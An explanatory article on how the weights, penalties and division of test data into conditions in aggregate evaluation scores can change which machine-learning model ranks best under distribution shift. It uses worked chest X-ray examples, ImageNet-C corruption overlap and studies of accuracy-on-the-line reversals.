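# How the weighting of test conditions in an aggregate score changes which model ranks best under distribution shift

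## What an aggregate score is, and how three rules can pick three winners

An aggregate score is one number that summarizes how an AI system did on several groups of test cases. Evaluators need one because they usually test systems in several settings, such as medical models on scans from different hospitals or chatbots on different categories of harmful request, and want to know which system did best overall. To combine the results, they have to decide how much each group counts and how heavily to penalize a bad result. Two evaluators with the same test results can name different winners if they make these decisions differently.

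The disagreement matters most under distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is later tested or used on. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe two common forms in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. In one, the test data come from places absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. In the other, every kind of test case also occurs in the training data, but in different proportions. Test cases are "in-distribution" if they come from the same source as the training data and "out-of-distribution" if they don't. Some evaluators create a shift on purpose. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes tests on new data that differ from the training data in one specific way, to see whether average performance drops.

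A condition is a group of test cases scored together, such as cases from one hospital or images with one kind of damage. The condition error is the share of those cases that the system gets wrong, so lower is better. In one WILDS dataset, the task is to classify land use from satellite images. Koh and colleagues report a classifier with 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, or condition errors of 44.7% and 67.2%. Its overall error across the two regions depends on how many images come from each. It is about 56% with equal numbers and about 47% with nine images from the Americas for every one from Africa.

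### Weights and penalties

Let eₖ be a system's error in condition k, and wₖ the weight of that condition. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The simplest aggregate score is the weighted mean, w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …, also known as a linear score.

Equal weighting (the macro-average) gives every condition the same weight, however many test cases it has. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), this plain mean is the default in many prominent test suites, including the language-model suites GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU. A pooled score (the micro-average) is the error over all test cases combined, so a condition with 1,000 cases counts ten times as much as one with 100. Use-frequency weighting weights each condition by its share of the cases the system will handle in use.

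Only use-frequency weighting gives a number with a direct practical meaning. If 8% of future cases come from some condition, that condition's error rate gets 8% of the weight, and the weighted mean is the error rate that users should expect. A pooled score has that meaning only if the test set happens to match the mix of conditions in real use, and often it doesn't. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) mentions a standard DNA dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, where the ratio in actual DNA is more like 1 to 20. Language-model tests have the same problem. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) points out that weighting every prompt equally assumes the prompts are a representative sample of some real use, and reports that other weights moved models by up to five places.

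The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes scores with both sorts of weights. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. For particular professions, its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks. A test of office workflows across business apps counts for 5% of both the general index and the legal one, but 35% of the index for strategy and operations.

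The other choice in an aggregate score is the penalty, which is what the evaluator does to each error before averaging. Leaving the errors unchanged gives the weighted mean. Squaring them, averaging, and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square score, in which large errors count disproportionately. Keeping only the largest error gives the worst-condition score. Koh and colleagues typically use average error when the test conditions are new to the system, and worst-condition error when only the proportions of the conditions have changed.

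*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula that keeps the two choices separate. The paper trains one model on data that stay on many separate devices by minimizing the sum over devices of pₖFₖ^(q+1)/(q+1). Here Fₖ is the model's loss on device k (a measure of how badly it does there), pₖ is the device's weight, and q sets the penalty. At q = 0 the formula is the ordinary weighted mean. As q grows, devices with high loss increasingly dominate the sum, and in the limit only the worst one matters. The same algebra can score finished systems by raising each error to a power r, taking the weighted mean, and then taking the r-th root. The weighted mean has r = 1, the root-mean-square score has r = 2, and the worst-condition score is the limit as r grows without bound (provided every condition has some weight).

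### One set of results, three winners

Suppose a hospital group must choose among three systems that read chest X-rays. All three were trained on images from the same model of scanner, which will supply 90% of the images they read in use. A newer scanner will supply 8%, and a portable bedside machine the remaining 2%. Images from the first scanner are in-distribution, and those from the other two machines are out-of-distribution. The figures are invented.

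| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, familiar scanner (90% of use) | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Error, newer scanner (8% of use) | 20 | 5 | 16 |
| Error, bedside machine (2% of use) | 40 | 35 | 16 |
| Weighted mean, use-frequency weights | **4.2** | 5.6 | 16 |
| Weighted mean, equal weights | 20.7 | **15** | 16 |
| Root-mean-square score, equal weights | 25.8 | 20.6 | **16** |
| Root-mean-square score, use-frequency weights | 8.2 | **7.0** | 16 |

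With use-frequency weights, A's score is 0.90 × 2 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.8 + 1.6 + 0.8 = 4.2. The same sum for B is 4.5 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 5.6. C's error is 16 in every condition, so its score is 16 whatever the weights. A has the lowest score and would make the fewest mistakes in the hospitals as described.

Equal weighting raises the bedside machine from 2% of the score to a third. A's mean becomes 62/3, or 20.7, and B's becomes 45/3, or 15, so B wins, one point ahead of C. If the evaluator keeps the equal weights but squares the errors, A's 40 becomes 1,600 and B's 35 becomes 1,225. The mean squares are 668 for A, 425 for B and 256 for C, and their square roots are 25.8, 20.6 and 16, so C wins. A rank reversal is a change like this in which of two systems scores better, when the test results stay the same and only the combining rule changes.

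Squaring favors even performance, but C's win in the third row also owes much to the equal weights. When the errors are squared and the weights follow use, as in the last row, the mean squares are 67.6 for A, 49 for B and 256 for C. B wins with a score of 7.0, and C finishes far behind. With those weights, C wins only if large errors are penalized much more harshly. B still wins when the errors are raised to the fourth power, and C narrowly wins at the fifth, with 16 against 16.015.

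Stating that a study used the root-mean-square score therefore describes its method only partly, because the weights must also be given. In this example, changing either the formula or the weights can change the winner, even when the other stays fixed.

### When one system leads another, and the break-even share

For linear scores there is a simple rule for any pair of systems. Subtract B's error from A's in each condition, multiply each difference by the weight of the condition, and add up. A beats B exactly when the sum is negative:

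w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + w₃(a₃ − b₃) < 0

Subtracting B's errors from A's gives differences of −3, +15 and +5 points. With use-frequency weights, these contribute −2.7, +1.2 and +0.1, for a total of −1.4, which is the gap between 4.2 and 5.6. A's three-point lead on the familiar scanner outweighs its fifteen-point deficit on the newer one because familiar images are more than eleven times as common. A linear comparison depends only on the differences between the systems' errors, so if both systems got another 20 points worse on the bedside machine, both scores would rise equally and the gap would not change.

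Evaluators seldom know the weights exactly, so it helps to turn the rule around and ask how much shift it would take to change the winner. Keep the newer scanner and the bedside machine in their ratio of 4 to 1, and let s be the share of use that the two make up together. Over those shifted images, A's average error is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24, and B's is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 35 = 11. A leads by 3 points on the familiar images and trails by 13 on the shifted ones, so the scores are equal when

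3(1 − s) = 13s, which gives s = 3/16 = 18.75%.

At this break-even share, both systems have an error of 6.125%. A has the lower average error at any smaller share of shifted images, and B at any larger one. The hospital group expects 10% shifted images, so A is the right choice for average error, though it would lose its lead if that share nearly doubled. The break-even share also depends on the 4-to-1 ratio. It would be 3/18, or 16.7%, if all the shifted images came from the newer scanner, and 3/8, or 37.5%, if they all came from the bedside machine.

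For root-mean-square scores, the same rule applies to the differences between squared errors, which are −21, +375 and +375. The break-even share falls from 18.75% to 21/396, or about 5.3%. The expected share of 10% lies between these two values, so B overtakes A in the last row of the table even though the weights are the same as in the first.

C is 11 points worse than B on each scanner and 19 points better on the bedside machine. Under linear scoring, it therefore beats B only if the bedside machine has more than 11/30 of the weight, or 36.7%. Equal weighting gives the bedside machine 33.3%, so C scores slightly below B.

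Drummond and Holte based a method of comparing classifiers on this geometry. They treat the positive and negative examples as the two conditions and plot a classifier's error against the share of positives in use. The plot is a straight line from its error on negatives to its error on positives, and the ranking of two classifiers reverses where their lines cross. In their example, a one-rule classifier and a decision tree learn to predict approvals from Japanese credit applications, and the lines cross at 44.5% approvals. Above that share the one-rule classifier makes fewer errors, and below it the tree does. The dataset itself also has 44.5% approvals, so anyone who scored the two classifiers only on that mix would see a tie and could think them interchangeable. A comparable German dataset has 70% approvals, so the one-rule classifier would make fewer errors there if the error rates carried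 over.

### Dominance, and why shift upsets it

Some pairs of systems have no break-even share. Take a system D with errors of 6, 5 and 36. B is better than D on the familiar scanner and the bedside machine and equal on the newer scanner, so no set of weights can put D ahead. We say that B dominates D. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) proved that one alternative ranks at least as high as another under all possible weights exactly when it is at least as good on every component. Their result applies to scores such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards. A ranking that holds under all possible weights must hold when all the weight is on a single component, so the leader has to be at least as good on each one.

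A system that dominates another also never ranks below it when the penalty changes, because squaring preserves the order of the errors, and a system with no larger error in any condition can't have the larger maximum. An evaluator who finds dominance can therefore rank the two systems without choosing a combining rule. None of A, B and C dominates another. Each is the best system in one of the conditions, so each wins under some set of weights.

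How often real systems swap ranks like this depends on what they learned. Training lowers a system's error through any regularity that works on the training data, even one that has nothing to do with the task. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes a diagnostic model that has come to associate an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays with a disease, a link researchers call a spurious correlation. At a hospital without the marking, the model could miss the disease. Using the correlation lowers error where the marking is present, so a model that relies on it can do better in-distribution than one that doesn't, and worse elsewhere, which is the same pattern as A and B on the two scanners.

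Across many models and benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a regularity known as "accuracy on the line". This suggests that reweighting test conditions seldom changes which model ranks best. If the regularity held strictly within every condition, the best model in-distribution would be the best everywhere and would rank first under any weighting. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the regularity often results from averaging over very different cases. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Over all the new images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and on new data was 0.86. They then searched for images on which the correlation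 was negative, and found a set of 55,000, or 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (those of the lining around the lungs) and on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest.

A search designed to find reversals will tend to find some, so the controls matter. Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one set of models and measured the correlation on others, and random selections of images kept the strong positive correlation. The size of the effect varied a lot. In a dataset where models learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and are then tested on sketches, the largest set with a correlation of −0.3 or lower held only 250 of 3,929 images. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, made a stronger claim to Jarvis, that the best average model could be the worst one for 6 to 75% of the new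 data. Those percentages match the sizes of the sets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, but a correlation is a tendency across many models, so the best average model need not be the worst on those sets.

The X-ray result still leaves the hospital group with a practical problem, because all 55,000 images come from the same collection as the roughly 16,000 on which the reversal was not found. An evaluator who treats that collection as one condition gets a single error rate for all the images and can't then weight the two groups separately.

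## Dividing the test data into conditions

An evaluator can change the weights in an aggregate score, without changing the formula, by dividing the test data into conditions differently. "Equal weight per condition" therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the list of conditions. If conditions have equal weight, splitting one in two doubles the total weight of its cases relative to each of the other conditions. Merging two conditions halves their combined weight relative to the rest.

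The three X-ray systems from the last section show how dividing the test data differently can change which system wins. Assume each system's error on a given type of machine is the same wherever the machine is used. With three equally weighted conditions, B won with a mean error of 15. If the hospital group lists the bedside machine twice, once for the emergency department and once for intensive care, the means become 25.5 for A, 20 for B and 16 for C, so C wins. If the group instead lists the familiar scanner separately for each of seven hospitals, there are nine conditions, and A wins with a mean of about 8.2 to B's 8.3.

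Only equal weights have this problem, with or without squaring. Use-frequency weighting avoids it because two bedside conditions with 1% of the images each still add up to 2%. The pooled score doesn't change either, because it depends only on the total number of errors. Duplicate conditions also leave the worst-condition score unchanged, but splitting a condition into unlike parts can raise it, because the worse part has a higher error than the whole.

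### Near-duplicates, and the case of ImageNet-C

Partial overlap between conditions is harder to notice than a condition listed twice under the same name. The best-studied example is ImageNet-C, a 2019 test of image classifiers by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. It applies fifteen kinds of artificial damage, called corruptions, to a standard set of photographs. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, and the others are snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. If a classifier that copes with one kind of noise copes with all three, an equal-weight average counts that skill three times.

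Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed a way to measure how much two corruptions overlap. They train three copies of the same network. The standard copy trains only on clean images, copy 1 trains on a mixture in which half the images have corruption 1, and copy 2 does the same with corruption 2. They then test all three copies on the clean test set and on two versions of it, one with each corruption. A copy's robustness to a corruption, R, is its accuracy on the corrupted images divided by its accuracy on the clean ones.

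If practice on corruption 1 also helps with corruption 2, and the other way round, the two overlap. The score compares this borrowed gain with the gain from practicing on the right corruption:

overlap = ½ × [ (R₂(copy 1) − R₂(standard)) / (R₂(copy 2) − R₂(standard)) + (R₁(copy 2) − R₁(standard)) / (R₁(copy 1) − R₁(standard)) ]

Here R₂(copy 1) is the robustness of copy 1 to corruption 2, and so on. A negative result counts as zero. For example, suppose the standard copy has a robustness of 0.5 to both corruptions, and each specialist reaches 0.9 on its own corruption. If copy 1 reaches 0.8 on corruption 2, it gains 0.3 over the standard copy, which is 75% of the 0.4 that copy 2 gains there. If copy 2 reaches 0.7 on corruption 1, it gains 50% of what copy 1 does. The overlap is the average of the two fractions, 0.625. The overlap of a corruption with itself is 1.

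Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C. The ones that damage fine texture (the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped heavily. They then compared several published training methods on the eight corruptions that contributed most to the total overlap (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation) and on the other seven. ANT trains a network on images with noise optimized to fool it. AugMix trains on random blends of ordinary image transformations, DeepAugment on images altered inside another network, and SIN+IN on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks. The table below gives errors relative to those of an older network, so lower is better. The column for all fifteen corruptions can be calculated from the two before it.

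| Training method | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | All fifteen, equal weight | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 77.3 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 69.6 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 65.5 | **50** | **63** |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 63.7 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | **59** | **63** | **60.9** | 60 | 72 |

ANT beats AugMix on the full test, 63.7 to 65.5 (lower is better). On average, ANT leads by 6 points on eight of the corruptions and trails by 3 on the other seven, so the two would tie if the group of eight had a third of the total weight. Weighting every corruption equally gives that group 8/15, or 53%. If an evaluator instead treated the eight as a single condition beside the other seven, their share would fall to an eighth, and AugMix would win by 65.1 to 67.0.

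A milder regrouping might not correct the imbalance toward noise and blur. ImageNet-C's corruptions are usually sorted into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Giving each of these families equal weight would slightly worsen the imbalance, raising the combined share of noise and blur from 7/15 to half of the total.

DeepAugment beats both methods on both groups, so it ranks first however the weight is divided between them. Adding more corruptions can change that. Laugros and colleagues looked for corruptions that overlap with nothing in ImageNet-C and found two. "Border" paints over the edge of the image, and "obstruction" covers a square somewhere in it. On these, DeepAugment is the worst of the five methods, behind even the standard network. If the group of eight, the group of seven and the new pair each had a third of the weight, AugMix would lead DeepAugment 62.5 to 62.7. The scores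 are rounded to whole points, so this is effectively a tie, but DeepAugment led by almost five points on the original fifteen corruptions.

Overlap alone doesn't prove that noise and blur have too much weight. A company whose cameras shake all day might want seven conditions for blur. Laugros and colleagues judge that coping with several kinds of blur is worth no more than coping with changes in brightness. That is a reasonable default for a general-purpose test, but it is a value judgment that their score can't settle. The score can show that the weight of 7/15 resulted from the choice of corruptions, not a deliberate decision about weighting.

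### Removing duplicates or sharing their weight

That paper's remedy is to add a corruption only if it overlaps with none already on the list. A follow-up by the same researchers gives a reason to be less strict. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) used a clustering algorithm to sort 40 candidate corruptions into six categories with similar patterns of overlap. Five had an obvious visual meaning (changes of position and shape, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artifacts, and color), and the sixth was mixed. As a check, they measured how much accuracy 21 classifiers lost to each corruption. On average, the losses correlated at 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories.

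They then tested which lists of corruptions best predict how classifiers cope with natural shifts, meaning those not generated by computer. They used five image collections, including hand-drawn sketches and objects photographed from odd angles. For each combination of list size and spread across categories, they drew 1,000 random lists. With six corruptions from two categories, the correlation with losses on the natural collections averaged 0.668. With six corruptions from all six categories, it averaged 0.716, higher than the average for either of two existing tests, one of which was ImageNet-C, with fifteen corruptions. Lists of twelve averaged 0.740 with two corruptions per category, but 0.680 when most of the corruptions came from a few categories.

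But going from one corruption per category to two and then three also helped, from 0.716 to 0.740 to 0.748. Overlapping corruptions still carry some separate information, which a rule that admits only one from each cluster loses. The gains are modest, and ImageNet-V2, a careful repeat of the original photograph collection process, contradicts the pattern. Both existing tests predicted it better (0.86 and 0.92) than the balanced lists of eighteen did (0.79), and the researchers had no explanation for this.

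If near-duplicate tests are worth keeping, they should split one weight between them. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) sets out what a fair rule for doing this must satisfy. Its language-model example is the GLUE suite, where a test of grammatical acceptability and a test of sentiment are known to be quite similar. The evaluator chooses a measure of distance between tests, and a formula turns the distances into weights. Every test must get some weight, tests in symmetric positions must get equal weight, a small change in one test must not change the weights much, and adding a near-copy must not change the weights of distant tests.

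Requiring a cluster of similar tests to keep a fixed total weight can make individual weights jump when the distances between tests barely change. Suppose test X is far from tests P, Q and R, which are close together. It seems right to give X half the weight and the cluster the other half. If P, Q and R are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. But if Q and R are much closer to each other than to P, the same reasoning inside the cluster gives P a quarter and Q and R an eighth each. P, Q and R can be arbitrarily close together in both cases, so a tiny change in the distances can move P from a sixth to a quarter. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop this requirement and keep only the weaker one about distant tests. They let the evaluator choose how to measure distance, so two people who disagree about how similar blur and pixelation are will still end up with different weights.

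### What later corruption tests changed

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that a classifier does well on a corruption when some of its training images happen to look similar, even if the corruption itself was kept out of training. For example, training images made by overlaying shifted copies of a picture look much like motion blur. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between dissimilarity and error was above 0.6. They built a new set, ImageNet-C-bar, from ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those 15, and methods designed for corruption robustness did markedly worse on it. Some still beat ordinary training, so part of the progress measured on ImageNet-C was real.

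In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of 400 million web images and easily found pictures with the blur, noise and compression of ImageNet-C. These conditions are therefore no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on such data. LAION-C instead uses six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips. Across nine web-trained models, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other common tests of this kind.

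That spread matters for weighting because a condition on which all systems score alike can't change their order in a weighted average, whatever its weight. If an evaluator gave LAION-C and ImageNet-C equal weight, LAION-C would probably determine most of the ranking. Its six distortions, which include mosaics, are meant to stand in for surprises that nobody can list in advance. They would rarely appear in users' photos, so weighting conditions by how often they occur in use would give them a share close to zero.

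ImageNet-C is still in use. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports separate results for ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and a set of twelve corruptions based on three-dimensional scenes. Keeping the sets separate is sensible, because combining them would again require a choice of weights. ImageNet-C would make up 41% of the total if each of the 37 corruptions had equal weight, but a third if each set did.

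Overlap between conditions may also be too unstable to base a permanent list on. Laugros and colleagues got nearly the same overlap scores from two network designs and concluded that the design hardly matters. Results for language models are less consistent. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models from two families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them at many points during training on seven unfamiliar datasets. They removed the part of each result that performance on the familiar data would predict, then correlated what was left. Two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, with no clear pattern by model size or family. These correlations are calculated within single models during training, so they don't directly show how finished systems would rank,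 and the experiments cover only one task. Still, they are evidence against permanently treating two conditions as duplicates.

The boundaries between published benchmarks are not a reliable way to divide tasks into conditions either. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares 16 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, across dozens of benchmarks. The researchers hid some results and tried to predict them from the rest. Other tasks in the same benchmark gave better predictions for 37 of 54 benchmarks, but tasks from other benchmarks did for the remaining 17. The researchers also treated tasks as independent if their correlation with one another was below 0.7. With only 16 agents, a measured correlation of 0.7 could reflect a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9, so this cut-off will misclassify many pairs.

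### Unlike cases in one condition

The opposite mistake is to group cases on which systems rank differently into one condition. Every case within a condition counts equally, so the condition's error is a pooled score weighted by how many cases of each kind the test set contains. Choosing the weights between conditions carefully does not control these weights.

Whether this does any harm depends on how often rankings reverse within a condition, and here the regularity called accuracy on the line seems reassuring. In its formal version, each model's two accuracies are first converted to a scale that stretches the ends, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2 (the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹). A group of models is on the line if, for some number a and a small tolerance ε, every one of them satisfies

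|Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) − a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data)| ≤ ε

A positive a is the usual case. When a is negative, the models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data.

Salaudeen and colleagues, whose X-ray result appeared in the last section, built a method called OODSelect to look for groups of new cases with a negative slope. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the familiar data and record which new cases each one gets right. Then they fix a number S and search for the S cases on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on familiar data. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so each case j gets a membership sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the computer adjusts all the memberships gradually to minimize

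correlation + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

The second term keeps the size of the subset near S. Each experiment uses 60% of the models for this search and 20% to choose its settings. The reported correlations come from the remaining 20%.

For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column repeats the measurement with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models.

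| New data | Cases | Correlation, all cases | Largest reversed subset | Correlation there | Rank correlation there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumor slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumor slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
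| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The −0.60 in the last section comes from a chart in the paper. The full results give −0.46 (standard error 0.14) for the same chest X-rays. The difference matters little because the reversal is much stronger in slightly smaller subsets. At 50,000 images, or 70% of the collection, both kinds of correlation are below −0.8.

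Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. The last column supports this for the X-rays and the online comments, but for hospital 5 and the sketches the correlation changes from negative to positive. In those two datasets, models with higher accuracy on familiar data still tend to rank higher on the selected cases, so a few models with extreme scores probably produced the negative correlations. For an evaluator who wants to know which model ranks best, these datasets offer little evidence of a hidden reversal.

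### Would a search find reversals anywhere?

With only two models, a search for a subset that reverses their ranking will succeed whenever each model is right on some case that the other gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, both models are right on 800, only the first is right on 100, only the second is right on 50, and neither is right on the last 50. The first model wins, 900 to 850. If we remove the 100 images that only the first got right, the second model wins on the remaining images by 850 to 800. This subset contains 90% of the images, but it need not reflect any real difference between cases, so the size of a reversed subset does not prove that there is one.

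The best evidence that the search found more than chance patterns comes from the separate test models. For the X-rays, the pattern stayed strong in these models, which took no part in the search. Models trained on the same data with similar designs may share quirks, so Salaudeen and colleagues also ran the selection with some design families and tested on others. The correlations changed in strength, but the researchers' conclusions held.

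The random subsets address only the objection that small samples alone might disrupt the linear relationship. For the X-rays, random subsets of 1,000 images or more had correlations between 0.66 and 0.86. The third control uses subsets of the cases that most models got wrong. It is meant to rule out difficulty as the explanation, but its usefulness depends on subset size. In the smallest subsets, the correlation is exactly zero for most datasets, presumably because almost no model got anything right. The control is much more informative at 50,000 X-rays, where the hardest images have a correlation of 0.80 and the selected ones −0.83. The control fails for hospital 5, where the 2,500 hardest slides have a rank correlation of −0.74, far lower than the 0.26 for the 2,500 slides chosen by the search.

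*OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, uses a stricter check of whether images suspected of being out of distribution are merely hard. If they are, the models that lose the most accuracy on them should also lose the most on other hard images. The researchers drew 1,000 sets of hard but ordinary photographs, and the models' losses on each set had a correlation above 0.9 with their losses on a reference set of hard photographs. The correlation for the suspect images was −0.65. A similar comparison would strengthen the case for several datasets in the table.

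The X-ray and comment results hold, at least for the kinds of models in the experiment. When Salaudeen and colleagues tried general vision-language models without training them on the task, the correlations were strongly positive nearly everywhere, including 0.94 for the X-rays. They point out that both sets of images may be new to those models, or both may have been in their training data. Either way, whether a subset reverses the correlation depends on what the models learned as well as on the images. The conference version by Salaudeen and colleagues also softens the preprint's claim that accuracy on the line "is often" an artifact of aggregation, saying instead that it "can be".

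Such a subset is also hard to turn into a named condition. A label for pleural conditions applies to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the whole collection, a real difference but far too small to define the group. The researchers also had AI models describe what set the selected images apart, but one suggestion for a dataset of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people was "x-ray or radiographic." Selecting the images that look least like the training data, which many evaluators would try first, did not find the reversals.

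### Conditions that are missing altogether

The test data may also lack some cases entirely. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine training methods on their DomainBed collection of seven datasets with deliberate shifts. Ordinary training, carefully done, matched the methods designed to cope with shift. This could mean that the special methods don't work. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, suggest instead that most of the datasets contain no shift that would hurt a model for relying on the wrong cue.

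Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to recognize a collapsed lung on X-rays but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Testing that model at a second hospital won't expose the shortcut if most patients in the new images have also been treated, even though the scanner and patients are different. The test needs images of untreated patients. More generally, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that the misleading cue must either reverse or become much less informative in the new data. The paper shows that when the cue reverses, "accuracy on the line", the correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the new data, is no longer strong.

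ColoredMNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits, is built to meet this condition. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes three groups of images. Color goes with the right answer in two of them, at strengths of 90% and 80%, and against it in the third. A classifier that used only color would have errors of about 10%, 20% and 90%, while a hypothetical classifier that used only shape might be wrong 25% of the time in every group. With equal weights, the shape classifier has the lower average error, 25% against 40%. Without the third group, the color classifier wins with an average of 15%, and no weighting of the two remaining groups can change that, because its error is lower in both. Adding more groups in which color helps has nearly the same effect as removing the third group. If the color classifier's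 errors in the helpful groups average 15%, the shape classifier still wins when one group in seven is reversed, but loses when only one in eight is.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets, found that most show accuracy on the line, and concluded that these are unsuitable for testing reliance on misleading cues. The strongest reply is that such datasets may represent real shifts quite well. If a cue works at every hospital where a model will run, relying on it adds little error on average, and a test that shows this is correct. The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. A user who wants the expected error rate can accept a dataset on the line, but a safety evaluator can learn very little from it about how a model will perform on a patient without a chest tube.

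OODSelect complicates the argument because it found reversals inside datasets from the same two suites, DomainBed and WILDS. Some of the harmful cases were already in those datasets, hidden by a larger or easier group. The first step for an evaluator with a dataset on the line is therefore to try dividing it. If no convincing division turns up, the next step is to collect new data.

### Where to draw the boundaries

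Evaluators should divide test data by how the cases arise, such as by machine, hospital or stage of treatment. A test set's own categories may reflect little more than how it was assembled. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) raises the same problem with image corruption tests and groups degradations by their cause in the formation of the image. Grouping by cause is also practical because someone can count how often each cause occurs. Evaluators should settle the list of conditions before seeing any scores, since having seven hospitals on one list and a single scanner on another was enough to change which of the X-ray systems ranked best.

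Related conditions should share a single weight that the evaluator sets for the family. If noise has a sixth of the total, three kinds of noise get an eighteenth each, and adding a fourth kind takes weight only from the other three. This serves most of the purpose of Berriaud and Wattenhofer's sharing rule without requiring a measure of distance between conditions, though someone still has to decide which conditions belong in a family.

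Splitting a condition makes sense when its parts differ in a way that can be named and the systems rank differently on them, preferably on new cases or models as well. Each part also needs enough data. With 100 cases and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 points, yet equal weighting gives that score as much influence as a precise one from 10,000 cases. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues used 4,368 images for each distortion at each level of intensity so that a difference of 3 points between models would be statistically significant. A report can list a part that is too small to score reliably, with its number of cases and its error, but leave it out of the average until there are more cases.

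The list also needs at least one condition in which the most likely shortcut fails. For the hospital group, this would be X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before anyone inserted a tube. These X-rays may be scarce in the archive, so the group may have to collect more.

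## Scoring by relative error, rank or win rate

An evaluator may rescale errors before averaging them because some conditions are much harder than others, or because results come in different units, such as error rates and seconds. Rescaling also weights the conditions. If an evaluator divides one condition's error by 10 and another's by 40 before taking the plain mean, a one-point difference in the first condition counts four times as much as one in the second.

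### Relative errors

The best-known score of this kind is the mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced together with ImageNet-C. Each of the fifteen corruptions comes in five levels of severity. To score a classifier on one corruption, the evaluator adds up its error rates at the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

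CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (AlexNet's E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅)

The mCE is the unweighted mean of the fifteen ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7. Dividing by AlexNet's error is meant to adjust for difficulty, since fog often hides an object more than extra brightness does.

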